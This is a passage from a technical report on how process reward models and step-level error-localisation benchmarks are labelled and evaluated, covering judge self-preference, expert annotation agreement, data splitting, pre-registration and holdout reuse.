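Suppose each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, each judge rates its own student 10 points higher than that, and the score is 10/50, or 20%. The score compares the win rates two judges give the same student, so the student's real quality largely cancels out.

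| Models used as both writers and judges | Students based on Mistral 7B | Students based on Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage occurs in most model pairs. But both of the affected pairs include Gemini, so the result may depend heavily on how Gemini's preferences differ from the others'. GPT-4o and LLaMA may be biased judges despite their near-zero scores. If they have the same preferences, each will favour the other's student as much as its own, and the bias will cancel out of the score.

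Further tests with GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students show that the effect depends on the relationship between writer and judge. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge came from the same family and series as the writer, and to 2.8% when it came from an older series. The score stayed high when the training text came from a model that had itself learned from the judge's writing, at 19.3% when the new student's data used the same prompts as before and 22.3% when it used different ones. New prompts did not reduce the leak, as one would expect if removing duplicates leaves the labeller's influence in place.

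Much of the effect seems to come from style. In a test with a newer Gemini as judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether an answer came from its student wouldn't help detect a conflict of interest.

### How much of this carries over to step labels?

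Leakage was greatest on subjective questions, such as writing and programming, and smallest on mathematical ones. Style can also have little effect on a first-error test, because the test compares two step numbers. Li and colleagues' main experiment taught students to imitate a model's text, whereas a PRM usually learns from a critic's verdicts. When each model only chose the better of two answers and the students learned from those choices, which is closer to PRM training, the leakage score was 5.2% instead of 23.6%. The greater danger for step labels is probably shared mistakes about the mathematics, which don't depend on style.

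A direct test would score the same PRMs on the same solutions twice, once with expert labels and once with labels from the training process. There seems to be no published test of this kind for first-error localisation. The closest evidence comes from teams of AI agents, where a model has to name the agent or step that caused a failure.

In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into successful agent runs, which gave them 9,533 failed runs in which the faulty agents were known. They trained models on most of these runs and tested them on 600 others and on *Who&When*, a benchmark of failures annotated by people. The table gives the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for naming the faulty agents.

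| Model and test | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, inserted errors | 27.6 | 60.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, human labels | 40.9 | 43.5 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, inserted errors | 35.8 | 76.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, human labels | 49.9 | 51.1 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 21.3 | 64.8 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, human labels | 27.8 | 45.5 | 50.9 |

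Supervised training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 41 points on inserted errors but by only 1 point on human labels. The trained model beat OpenAI's o3, which had none of this training, by 36 points on inserted errors (o3 scored 40.3) but trailed it by 2 points on human labels (o3 scored 53.1). For all three trained models, supervised training scored far higher than reinforcement learning on inserted errors but lower on human labels, so a developer who tested only on inserted errors would have chosen the wrong method each time. The supervised score on inserted errors kept rising with more passes over the training data, while the score on *Who&When* peaked after two passes.

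Shared labels aren't the only possible reason the models did worse on *Who&When*. It contains different agent systems and tasks, so they might have done worse there even with perfect training labels. The test on inserted errors may also contain some of the same problems as the training set, because Kong, Zhang and colleagues made several failed versions of each successful run and seem to have split the data by run. Supervised training did raise Qwen3-8B's score on human labels by nearly 18 points, so some of the learning transferred.

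Step-level evidence is weaker. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on labels made partly by inserting errors and partly by correcting steps and replaying the run. With the reference solution available, the model beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 19.5 points on mathematical runs from the same pipeline, but by only 2 to 3 points on the two parts of *Who&When*. However, it also led by only 3 points on the pipeline's coding test set and 6 on its general agent test set. The mathematical set seems to have had only about 60 runs, judging by the percentages, so the large lead could partly be luck.

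### One prompt for the reward and the score

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a partial case, because training and testing share a scoring prompt but the reference labels come from people. The benchmark tests proof checkers on 888 model-written proofs annotated by experts. A checker has to judge whether each proof is valid and explain any errors. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the checker's output with the expert's annotation and gives 1 for an exact match, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a poor match and 0 for the wrong verdict. Kong, Wu and colleagues used the same model and scoring prompt to compute the reward when they trained their own checker.

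The experts' annotations limit what can go wrong, because a checker that calls an invalid proof valid gets 0, however well it writes. But the matching model could sometimes be too lenient, for example by accepting a vague explanation that mentions the right step. Training would then reward vague explanations, and the benchmark would count them as successes. The matching model agreed with experts 96.7% of the time, but that rate could fall for a checker trained to maximise the matching model's scores.

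The main results for the trained checker avoid this issue because they count only whether its verdict was right. On 94 proofs held out from training, the harmonic mean of its accuracies on valid and invalid proofs was 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The training and test data are more likely to overlap in their problems, since the training data contained about 2,000 annotated proofs of the benchmark's own problems. The checker may therefore have seen other proofs of the problems it was tested on. That matters little for grading new proofs of those problems, which was its purpose, but its accuracy on new problems could be lower.

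### The case for model-made test labels

Model-made labels are fast and cheap, so researchers can test on more data, more often and on a wider range of tasks. Dietz and colleagues recognise these benefits, and their analysis shows that a model judge can rank systems much as people do when the systems don't use the judge. Model labels can also agree closely with human ones on average. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label whether solutions were correct, and its labels matched human ones on 91% to 95% of a test sample, depending on the dataset.

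High agreement limits how wrong a score can be. Shared errors can't exceed the labeller's errors, so c lies between 0 and w, and the error in a score, 2c − w, lies between −w and +w. If the labels are 93% accurate, no score can be off by more than 7 points, and no gap between two models by more than 14. A 30-point lead would therefore be real, but a 5-point lead might not be. *Knowing Before Saying* still used human labels to test its first model and advises caution about using model labels in evaluation.

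First-error labels are rarely that accurate. GPT-4o located only 45% of the errors in the olympiad-level part of ProcessBench. Labels like those could introduce an error larger than almost any difference between models that a researcher would want to measure. Average agreement also hides this weakness, since a labeller can be very accurate on easy problems and poor on the hard ones needed to tell strong models apart.

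Nor does scale help with shared mistakes. For a model that scores 80%, a test with 400 labels has a margin of error of about 4 points, and one with 40,000 labels has a margin of about 0.4. The second test gives a more precise estimate of agreement with the labeller, but the error of 2c − w stays the same. More judges help less than one might expect, too. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges built from five open models. They estimate the number of independent judges that would give as much information as

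n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For their ten judges, this comes to about 3.5. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In 28% of one set of comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent evidence found a statistically significant difference and a sounder test did not.

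Shared errors can also be rare. *SynthAVE* (2026), a dataset of product attributes for online shops, used a panel of models to check labels made by another model. The panel agreed with 88.9% of the labels, and an expert audit suggested that about 2.4% of those were wrong. That is 2.1% of all the labels, compared with an overall error rate of 9.5%, so the panel shared only about 22% of the labeller's mistakes. At that rate, a circular test would underestimate the panel's accuracy. But the panel had not been trained on the labels, and identifying a product's attributes is much easier than checking an olympiad proof.

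A common remedy is to use a different model for testing. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends a judge from outside the training judge's family, human labels or a score that a program can verify. *AudioProcessBench* used both Gemini and Qwen models to label steps because two models from one family might make the same mistakes. Changing families should remove most of the style effects that Li and colleagues measured, but it does less to prevent shared mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between frontier and small open models was only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time.

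*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of models that score long research reports, defends its model-made labels more fully. Its two main judges aren't among the 19 models tested, people checked every label, and classifiers unrelated to the judges ranked consistently across parts of the benchmark. Keeping the main judges out of the test rules out the most direct form of self-preference, but some of the tested models could still share the judges' mistakes. The consistent rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because unrelated systems can have the same bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of judge and found that they agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. This may be partly because the human raters followed unstated conventions or disagreed among themselves.

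Human checking is the strongest of the three points, provided that the checkers form their own opinions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this on a subjective task, assigning themes to quotations. A Llama model had an average F1 of 0.44 when scored against labels from people working without suggestions, and 0.62 when scored against GPT-4's labels. Models also scored significantly higher against labels from people who had seen a model's suggestions before choosing.

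## How are expert labels made, and how far can they be trusted?

Expert labels can expose a circular test only if the experts reach their own conclusions and agree on what counts as the first error. Meeting these conditions takes a lot of work, as shown by ProcessBench, the source of most of the localisation scores so far.

### How ProcessBench got its labels

Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had to complete a tutorial and pass an examination. Each annotator read a problem and a model's solution, already divided into steps, and gave the index of the earliest error, or −1 if there was none. The guidelines described four kinds of error: wrong mathematics, invalid logic, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. Annotators could also mark errors of other kinds, using their own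 expertise.

Even mathematics doctoral students found the olympiad problems hard. When they weren't sure how to solve one, they hesitated over their labels, which affected the speed and quality of labelling. The team therefore gave them the reference solutions and answers, but still told them to check every step of the model's solution.

Three experts labelled each solution. If their labels differed, a fourth expert labelled it, followed by a fifth if there were still not three matching labels. If no label had three votes after the fifth expert (for example, 2, 2, 4, 4 and −1), the team discarded the solution. About 30% of solutions were lost during annotation.

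The table shows how many experts it took to get three matching labels.

| Problems | Flawed: 3 experts | Flawed: 4 experts | Flawed: 5 experts | Correct: 3 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 published solutions, but on fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. These figures exclude the discarded solutions, on which the first three never agreed. If the published solutions are 70% of those the experts labelled, the first three agreed on only about 46% of all labelled solutions.

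Experts agree less on flawed solutions, partly because two experts who both see that a solution is wrong can still name different steps as the first error.

### Errors that most experts miss

As with consensus filtering, requiring matching labels removes mistakes made by a single expert more reliably than mistakes several experts share. Suppose a solution has a subtle error at step 5, and each expert has a 40% chance of finding it and otherwise gives the label −1 (no error). With only two possible labels, one of them must have three votes by the time the fifth expert answers, so the team never discards the solution. The label with three votes is −1 about 68% of the time.

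Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer but no reported error. This rule can't catch errors that experts missed in solutions with a correct final answer, so missed errors are most likely to remain there, under the label −1 (no error). The team rarely had to apply the rule, but that doesn't show that experts rarely miss errors, because the experts had the reference answers and could keep looking when they saw that a final answer was wrong.

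### What discarding removes

If no label has three votes out of five, at most two experts returned −1 (no error), so at least three reported an error. The team therefore discarded a solution for disagreement only when most of its annotators considered it flawed.

This affects the earlier figure that 259 (51.8%) of the 500 published Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contain a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues don't break the discards down by subset, but if they discarded 30% of these solutions too, the experts would have labelled about 714, and a majority would have reported an error in each of the 214 discarded solutions. Counting those as flawed would raise the share to about 66%.

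Discarding also makes the remaining solutions easier. The team fixed the number of published solutions in each subset, so the share of olympiad problems didn't change, but the mix of solutions within each subset probably did. Suppose half the flawed solutions have clear errors, which each expert locates correctly 90% of the time, and half have subtle ones, which each expert locates 50% of the time. If wrong labels never match, the rule keeps 99% of the clear cases and 50% of the subtle ones, so the subtle share falls from a half to a third. With these invented numbers, 25% of the flawed solutions are discarded. Of those that remain, 57% need three experts, 27% four and 16% five, which is close to the real figures for flawed MATH solutions.

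A high localisation F1 on ProcessBench therefore shows that a model can find errors whose position experts agree on. Disputed solutions could still be useful for testing the simpler task of judging whether a solution contains an error.

Discussion is another way to settle disagreements, and it keeps more solutions. For LSR-Ben, the science and logic benchmark, Sun and colleagues showed annotators each other's conflicting labels and reasons over two rounds. They then kept any label that two of the three annotators supported, and discarded about 15% of solutions. All three annotators agreed on 72% to 92% of the published solutions, depending on the subject. These rates look better than ProcessBench's, but they were measured after the annotators had tried to persuade each other, which can correct an oversight but can also spread one person's mistake to the others. *AgentProcessBench* (2026),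 a benchmark of tool-using agents, also used discussion to reach consensus.

### Three other ways to make a test set

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had people grade every step of long olympiad solutions. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had a model insert errors into correct solutions, and people checked a sample. For *AudioProcessBench*, two models labelled solutions and people reviewed the labels.

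| | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | PRMBench | AudioProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 3,400 | 200 | 6,216 | 3,872 |
| Origin of the errors | Natural | Natural | Mostly inserted by GPT-4o | Natural |
| Source of the first label | Expert | Expert | The inserted error | Two models |
| Human checking | Three to five experts per solution | One grading round, three of review | Five volunteers checked 10% | Full review of disputed solutions, spot checks of the rest |
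| Published agreement | By subset | None | Over 92% of changes judged correct | Over 95% between two people in spot checks |

Hard2Verify covers 80 recent olympiad problems, each answered by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Pandit and colleagues dropped 40 of the 240 responses for flaws such as a few very dense steps, leaving 200 responses with 1,860 steps in total. The data company Turing supplied 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The researchers first graded three responses themselves and used a pilot study to refine the instructions.

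Grading a response took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took 63. For 200 responses, that comes to 510 hours, which matches the reported total of "over 500 hours". The 63 minutes therefore probably covers all three rounds of review, or about 21 minutes each. That may be long enough to check a grader's reasoning, but probably not to regrade a difficult proof from scratch. The three reviews are valuable, but they aren't equivalent to three independent labels. Without agreement figures, readers also can't easily know how often reviewers changed a label or which solutions remained doubtful.

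When errors are inserted deliberately, their positions are known in advance, but a label is right only if the original solution was sound and the change made it wrong. Song and colleagues started with PRM800K solutions that human annotators had marked correct throughout, and asked GPT-4o to add particular kinds of errors. Volunteers judged over 92% of the changes they checked to be correct and reasonable. If the rest of the dataset is similar, up to about 500 solutions could have faulty changes.

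People scored 83.8 on PRMBench, compared with 68.8 for the best model in the original tests. The score averages two F1s, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps, so it isn't the percentage of steps that people judged correctly. The 16-point gap to a perfect score could come from human mistakes, faulty labels or unclear categories. People scored lowest (80.2) on redundant steps, which PRMBench counts as errors even though they don't make the solution wrong.

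Inserted errors also occur in different places from natural ones. In PRMBench, the first error is at step 7.8 on average, in solutions averaging 13.4 steps. In ProcessBench, many errors occur within the first few steps.

AudioProcessBench is closest to the consensus filtering described earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus labelled every step of each solution, and the research team sorted the solutions by how well the models agreed. Where the models disagreed, two people labelled the solution independently and a third settled any dispute. Where they agreed completely, people checked only a random sample of 200 solutions.

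The two human checkers agreed with each other on over 95% of error positions in that sample. *AudioProcessBench* treats this as evidence that the models' shared labels are reliable, but it doesn't report how often the checkers agreed with the models, and two people can agree with each other while both disagree with the models. The models were also instructed to prefer "correct" if they were still unsure about a sound after listening again. If both models missed the same faint sound for that reason, they would agree, and the mistake would get through without a full review.

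By this report's definitions, many AudioProcessBench labels are weak labels with a human spot check. Gemini-3-Flash, which has the highest score on the benchmark, belongs to the same family as one of the labelling models, so shared mistakes could account for part of its lead.

### Shared references and shared tools

Experts who work separately can still make the same mistake if they all use the same reference solution. ProcessBench's annotators did, which could lead several of them to distrust a valid but unfamiliar method, or to overlook a gap in a model's solution that resembles the reference. Three matching labels are then weaker evidence than three matching labels from people who solved the problem themselves. However, Zheng and colleagues found that annotators did worse without references, so removing the references might have replaced shared mistakes with a larger number of individual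 ones.

Hard2Verify's graders had official solutions too, with a warning that other approaches could be valid. They could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. If many of them asked similar models about a difficult step, the same mistakes could appear in several supposedly separate reviews.

In ProcessBench, a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, affected the labels less directly. Its answer checks affected only the balance of the sample, but it also inserted the breaks between steps, which determine the possible labels. If a paragraph contains a correct substitution followed by a wrong calculation, a break between them moves the first error one step later.

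The model also altered the text of fewer than 0.5% of solutions while dividing them. Zheng and colleagues removed the solutions whose final answers changed. Experts labelled the remaining text, including any other alterations, so these should have done little damage.

The same Qwen model later labelled training data for the consensus-filtered PRMs, which Alibaba's Qwen team also made. It didn't label the test solutions, so this isn't the circularity described in the previous section. But the PRMs may benefit from similar step breaks in the training and test solutions, or from Qwen models having written many of the test solutions.

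### When reviewers start from a model's label

Checking a proposed label is faster than making one from scratch, but a reviewer may accept a plausible mistake. In an earlier study of quotation themes, models scored higher against labels from people who had seen a model's suggestions. No comparable controlled experiment seems to exist for first-error labels, so the size of the effect for step-by-step solutions is unknown.

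Testing a model against corrected versions of its own labels can inflate its score. Suppose a model's yes-or-no labels are wrong 20% of the time, and reviewers correct half of the mistakes without adding any. The reviewed labels are then 90% accurate. They differ from the model's labels only where reviewers made corrections, so the model scores 90% against them, although its true accuracy is 80%. Now suppose experts work without the model's labels and are also right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent of the model's, the model scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, which is 16 points lower even though the two sets of labels are equally accurate.

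The number of labels reviewers correct doesn't measure how many mistakes they accept. Human reviewers audited all of *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark of agent runs, before its release. They changed 165 detailed labels, such as the source of a risk, but only five verdicts on whether a run was safe. The original verdicts may have been very accurate, or the reviewers may have been reluctant to overturn them.

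Independent labels can distinguish these possibilities. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), a study of abnormal behaviour in agent runs, people labelled 300 runs independently of the automatic labels and judged 25 abnormal. The automatic process flagged those 25 and another 20 that people had judged normal. The two sets of labels matched on 93% of runs, but all the disagreements were false alarms, which made up nearly half of the runs flagged. The human labels were also uncertain, because annotators agreed on only 118 of the 140 runs they compared (84.3%).

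Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, a benchmark of medical reasoning, combined model-inserted errors with review by 86 physicians. For 1,000 cases, physicians made a second, blinded set of labels. The two sets matched on 84.7% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, about 51% from these figures. Agreement on single steps can't be compared directly with ProcessBench's agreement on an exact index. If disagreements were independent from step to step, two physicians would agree on every step of a six-step solution only 0.847⁶ = 37% of the time, though real disagreements probably cluster in certain solutions.

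MedPRMBench also checked its experts against models, adopting a physician's correction only if at least two of three models supported it. It excluded 1,600 of the 14,982 candidates because the corrections failed this vote. The vote could catch careless corrections, but it would also remove cases that a test of medical reasoning especially needs, those in which the physician was right and most of the models were wrong.

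In otherwise matched runs, training on physician-reviewed data raised the detection rate for wrong steps by 6.55 percentage points and cut the false alarm rate on error-free solutions from 5.6% to 2.1%. The test labels came from the same review process, so part of this gain could come from the model learning the reviewers' conventions.

### What counts as the first error?

Careful experts can also give different labels because they use different definitions. Consider this solution to √(x + 2) = x:

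- Step 0 squares both sides and gets x + 2 = x².
- Step 1 solves this equation and gets x = 2 or x = −1.
- Step 2 states that the original equation has two solutions, 2 and −1.

Only 2 is a solution, because the square root of 1 is 1, not −1. Squaring is valid but can introduce extra solutions, so the writer needed to check the results or note that x can't be negative. One expert might choose step 0, where the writer lost that condition, while another might choose step 2, which contains the first false statement. ProcessBench's definition includes missing conditions, so it could support either label.

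Wang and colleagues describe this as a difference between where an error originates and where it becomes visible. They check whether the problem and earlier steps support each step, and whether that step provides a valid basis for the next one. A step can pass the first check and fail the second. They prove that a checker that looks only backwards can't always find the earliest point where such a conflict becomes detectable, because two solutions can look the same up to a given step and differ afterwards. Many PRMs score a step without seeing the later ones. Experts read the whole solution, so they may choose an origin that such a PRM can't yet recognise.

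Hard2Verify has an explicit rule for missing cases. If the overall proof omits a case, graders mark the final step wrong, because the missing case has no text to mark. If an intermediate result omits one, they mark the step that states the result. The rule makes labels more consistent, but it places some error labels later than the point where the argument became incomplete.

How graders label steps that build on an earlier error doesn't usually change the first-error label, as explained in the first section, but it can greatly affect step-by-step scores. Hard2Verify's graders marked all such steps wrong. The published accuracies imply that 158 of its 200 responses contain an error. Since 780 steps are marked wrong, about 622 of them come after the first error, and many of those labels could change if graders judged each step on its own.

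AudioProcessBench's labelling models marked a false claim as an error only if the final answer contained it or a later step leading to that answer relied on it. This rule could move the first error or remove it altogether. The instructions describe it as ProcessBench's convention, but Zheng and colleagues' published definition contains no such general rule.

The table applies these conventions to four simple cases.

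| Case | One possible label | Another possible label |
|---|---|---|
| False remark at step 1, never used | 1 under Hard2Verify's rules | −1 under AudioProcessBench's rule |
| True but redundant step 2 | −1 under ProcessBench's definition | 2 under PRMBench's categories |
| Condition lost at step 0, false conclusion at step 2 | 0 if the label marks the origin | 2 if it marks the first false statement |
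| Error at step 2, fully corrected at step 4 | 2 if any error counts | −1 if only errors that affect the answer count |

Models that reason at length often correct themselves. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes two rules for labelling the steps after a mistake. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on the mistake is also wrong. Under "error cessation", a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, valid approach. The labels can therefore switch back from wrong to correct, which a single first-error index can't record.

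Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the writer later corrected. The PRMs had to judge whether each solution was correct, and the right verdict for both sets was "correct". Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was right on 98% of the error-free set and 88% of the self-corrected set. Skywork's PRM scored 93% and 59%, and Math-Shepherd's 79% and 27%.

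If any error makes a solution flawed, as in ProcessBench, the solutions in the self-corrected set should be judged flawed instead. The three scores on that set become 12%, 41% and 73%, so the worst PRM becomes the best even though its output hasn't changed. Both rankings are valid, because a teacher may want to find every mistake, while someone who needs a usable solution may not care about a mistake the writer has fixed.

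### Has anyone rechecked the labels?

No other group seems to have published a re-audit of ProcessBench's labels. The closest evidence is about the underlying problems. *KisMATH* (2025) examined 1,000 problems from the GSM8K test set, which also supplied ProcessBench's grade-school problems. It checked cases where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the reference answer and found 11 wrong reference answers and nine ambiguous questions. The true numbers could be higher, because this method can't find a wrong reference answer that o3 also gives.

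Even a 1.1% rate of wrong reference answers can matter in a test that deliberately includes many rejected solutions. Suppose a model solves 90% of 1,000 problems, 11 of which have wrong reference answers. A final-answer check rejects about 99 wrong solutions to the other problems and about 10 correct solutions to these 11, so about 9% of the rejected solutions are correct. ProcessBench drew half of its grade-school solutions from those rejected by such a check. The team discarded a rejected solution if the experts recognised that it was correct, but it stayed in the test with a wrong label if they trusted the reference answer and marked a correct step as wrong.

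ProcessBench's hardest problems come from Omni-MATH, which now has a cleaned and filtered version, Omni-MATH 2. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) uses the new version to study how models review each other's mathematics. A re-audit of ProcessBench could start with solutions to the problems that Omni-MATH 2 changed or removed. It would also need a random sample of the other solutions, especially those with right answers and the label −1 (no error), where an error that most experts missed would be hardest to notice.

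## How should held-out expert labels be used to confirm a result?

Expert labels are scarce, and they become less useful as a test each time someone uses them to improve a model. A careful team therefore makes almost every decision before scoring a model on them.

### Splitting the data

The team should start by dividing the data by problem, not by solution. Suppose it has eight solutions to each problem and puts a random 20% of all solutions in the test set. Almost every test solution will then have another solution to the same problem in the training set, because the chance that the other seven all land in the test set is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. A PRM could learn from the training labels that the answer to a problem is 152, and then judge a test solution by its answer without checking the steps. Keeping all eight solutions on the same side of the split prevents this.

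The next step is to remove overlaps with outside training data. ProcessBench and PRM800K both use problems from the MATH dataset. Before training their own PRM on PRM800K, Zheng and colleagues removed every training example whose problem also appears in ProcessBench. It usually makes sense to remove shared problems from the training set, because expert test labels are harder to replace. Problems circulate with small changes in wording, so a search for identical text will miss some. Searching for long shared phrases and reading the closest matches should find more.

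This doesn't account for the base model's earlier training. ProcessBench's problems come from public datasets, so a base model may have been trained on them before it was trained as a PRM. Comparing PRMs built on the same base model cancels part of any advantage this gives. Removing it completely requires problems newer than the base model's training data.

The test should also include solutions from models that wrote none of the training solutions, since a PRM may learn patterns specific to particular models. All twelve models that wrote ProcessBench's solutions belong to the Qwen and Llama families, and Qwen models wrote 2,334 of the 3,400 solutions. A PRM trained only on Qwen solutions could be tested on the 1,066 Llama solutions to see how it performs on an unfamiliar family. Rahman and colleagues trained their PRM on solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which isn't one of the twelve, so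 the test solutions came from new models but mostly from a familiar family. The mix of models also changes with difficulty, because Zheng and colleagues left the four weakest models out of the two olympiad-level subsets. A lower score on those subsets could come from the harder problems, the different mix of models or both.

### Tuning on other solutions

A PRM names the first step that scores below a threshold, so its answer depends on the threshold. Suppose a solution has four steps, numbered from 0, that score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first error is at step 2. A threshold of 0.5 correctly gives step 2, but 0.7 gives step 1, which is too early, and 0.25 gives step 3, which is too late. Choosing a threshold, prompt or training checkpoint requires expert-labelled solutions. These solutions should form a development set that shares no problems with the test set but covers a similar range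 of difficulty.

Zheng and colleagues instead tuned the threshold of two Skywork PRMs on ProcessBench's own grade-school problems, which also count towards the average score. The larger Skywork PRM averages 42.1 over all four subsets, against 31.5 for Math-Shepherd's PRM. Without the grade-school problems, the averages are 32.5 and 26.0, so Skywork's lead falls from 10.6 points to 6.5. Tuning may not explain the whole drop, since the Skywork PRM could also be better at easy problems.

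Good development data is hard to find. Zheng and colleagues count only 90 solutions in PRM800K's test data that are suitable for first-error localisation. Many of the others stop at the first error, which reveals its position. A team could reserve some of ProcessBench's problems for development, but its score on the rest would not be directly comparable with published scores on the full benchmark.

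### Fixing the test in advance

Before opening the test set, the team should write down:

- the exact model version, threshold and prompt
- the metric, and the model to compare against
- the statistical test, and the result that would count as success
- the number of samples each model gets, and the score for an output with no valid index.

Published ProcessBench results show why the metric belongs on this list. Zheng and colleagues' PRM averages 56.5 F1, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, used as a critic, averages 56.1. The PRM leads on MATH and OlympiadBench, by 2.5 and 1.8 points, while the critic leads on GSM8K and Omni-MATH, by 0.7 and 2.0 points. Someone who chose the metric after seeing these scores could present either model as the winner. The number of samples also matters, since Zheng and colleagues scored open critics by majority vote over eight samples but o1-mini on only one.

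The team then runs the test once and reports the result, whatever it is. Changing the model in response turns the test solutions into development data, so the team would need new expert-labelled solutions to confirm an improvement.

*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of committing to a test in advance. The benchmark consists of first-person videos divided into 3,014 short steps, each with a description of what the person is trying to do. To find out how many of these annotations were sound, Pan and colleagues drew a sample of 756 steps before seeing any audit result, using a fixed random seed and covering every video. They also published checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the sample list. Three reviewers who hadn't worked on the original annotations then judged every sampled step against seven criteria, without seeing model predictions or one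 another's decisions.

Of the 756 steps, 724 (95.8%) met all the criteria, with a 95% interval of 94.1% to 97.0%. Pan and colleagues reported the rate from before they corrected the other 32 steps. If the 2,258 steps outside the sample are similar, about 96 of them are also faulty.

The audit tested annotations, not a model, but the same procedure would work for a set of expert-labelled solutions. A checksum shows that a list hasn't changed since the checksum was computed, but not when it was computed. It therefore needs to be published, or given to a third party, before anyone knows the results.

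### How reuse wears out a test set

A test score depends partly on luck, because a model may happen to suit the particular solutions in the test. The typical size of this random error is called the *standard error*. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions of a PRM on ProcessBench, and each score has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. Versions of one PRM tend to make similar mistakes, which makes this overestimate smaller. With a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, the best score would be about 0.8 points too high on average.

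This calculation covers only one round of selection. The problem can get worse when developers use each result to decide what to try next. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and an independent random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

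The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set and kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout set. The analyst then combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the same holdout set but only about 50% on fresh data. Each correlation was tiny, but a rough calculation suggests that an average chance correlation of about 0.015 per attribute is enough to produce this result, because all 500 raise the holdout score.

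In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Dwork and colleagues also present a remedy, an algorithm called *Thresholdout*. The developer never sees the holdout data and submits each model to the algorithm, which compares the model's scores on the training and holdout sets. If the scores are close, the algorithm returns the training score. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. The developer therefore learns very little about individual holdout examples and can't easily tune a model to them. In the simulation, Thresholdout correctly showed that the classifier was no better than chance, to within its tolerance.

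*The Generic Holdout* compares how many questions different methods can support with a holdout set of n examples. The number can grow exponentially with n if nobody chooses a question in response to earlier answers. It grows only in proportion to n with ordinary adaptive reuse, and in proportion to n² with the reusable holdout. Dwork and colleagues describe their reusable holdout more generously, proving that their Thresholdout algorithm can handle exponentially many questions as long as the developer has overfitted the training set on fewer than roughly n² of them. A team can't tell from these growth rates alone how many times it can safely use a particular benchmark.

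ProcessBench lacks this protection because its labels are public. Developers can score as many versions as they like, and a new model may have trained on the labels. Dietz and colleagues treat such leaks, and tuning a system to a test, as separate risks from circular evaluation. A test with excellent independent labels can therefore still give inflated scores.

A hidden test set behind Thresholdout would help catch serious overfitting, but it couldn't confirm a small improvement. The simulation used a threshold of 4 percentage points, and many published differences in localisation F1 are smaller than that. Confirming those differences still requires a test set that nobody has used.

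### How precise is a localisation F1?

Localisation F1 combines two accuracies, each with its own random error. If a is the accuracy on n_f flawed solutions and c is the accuracy on n_c correct ones, the variance of F1 (the square of its standard error) is approximately

Var(F1) ≈ [2c² / (a + c)²]² × a(1 − a) / n_f + [2a² / (a + c)²]² × c(1 − c) / n_c

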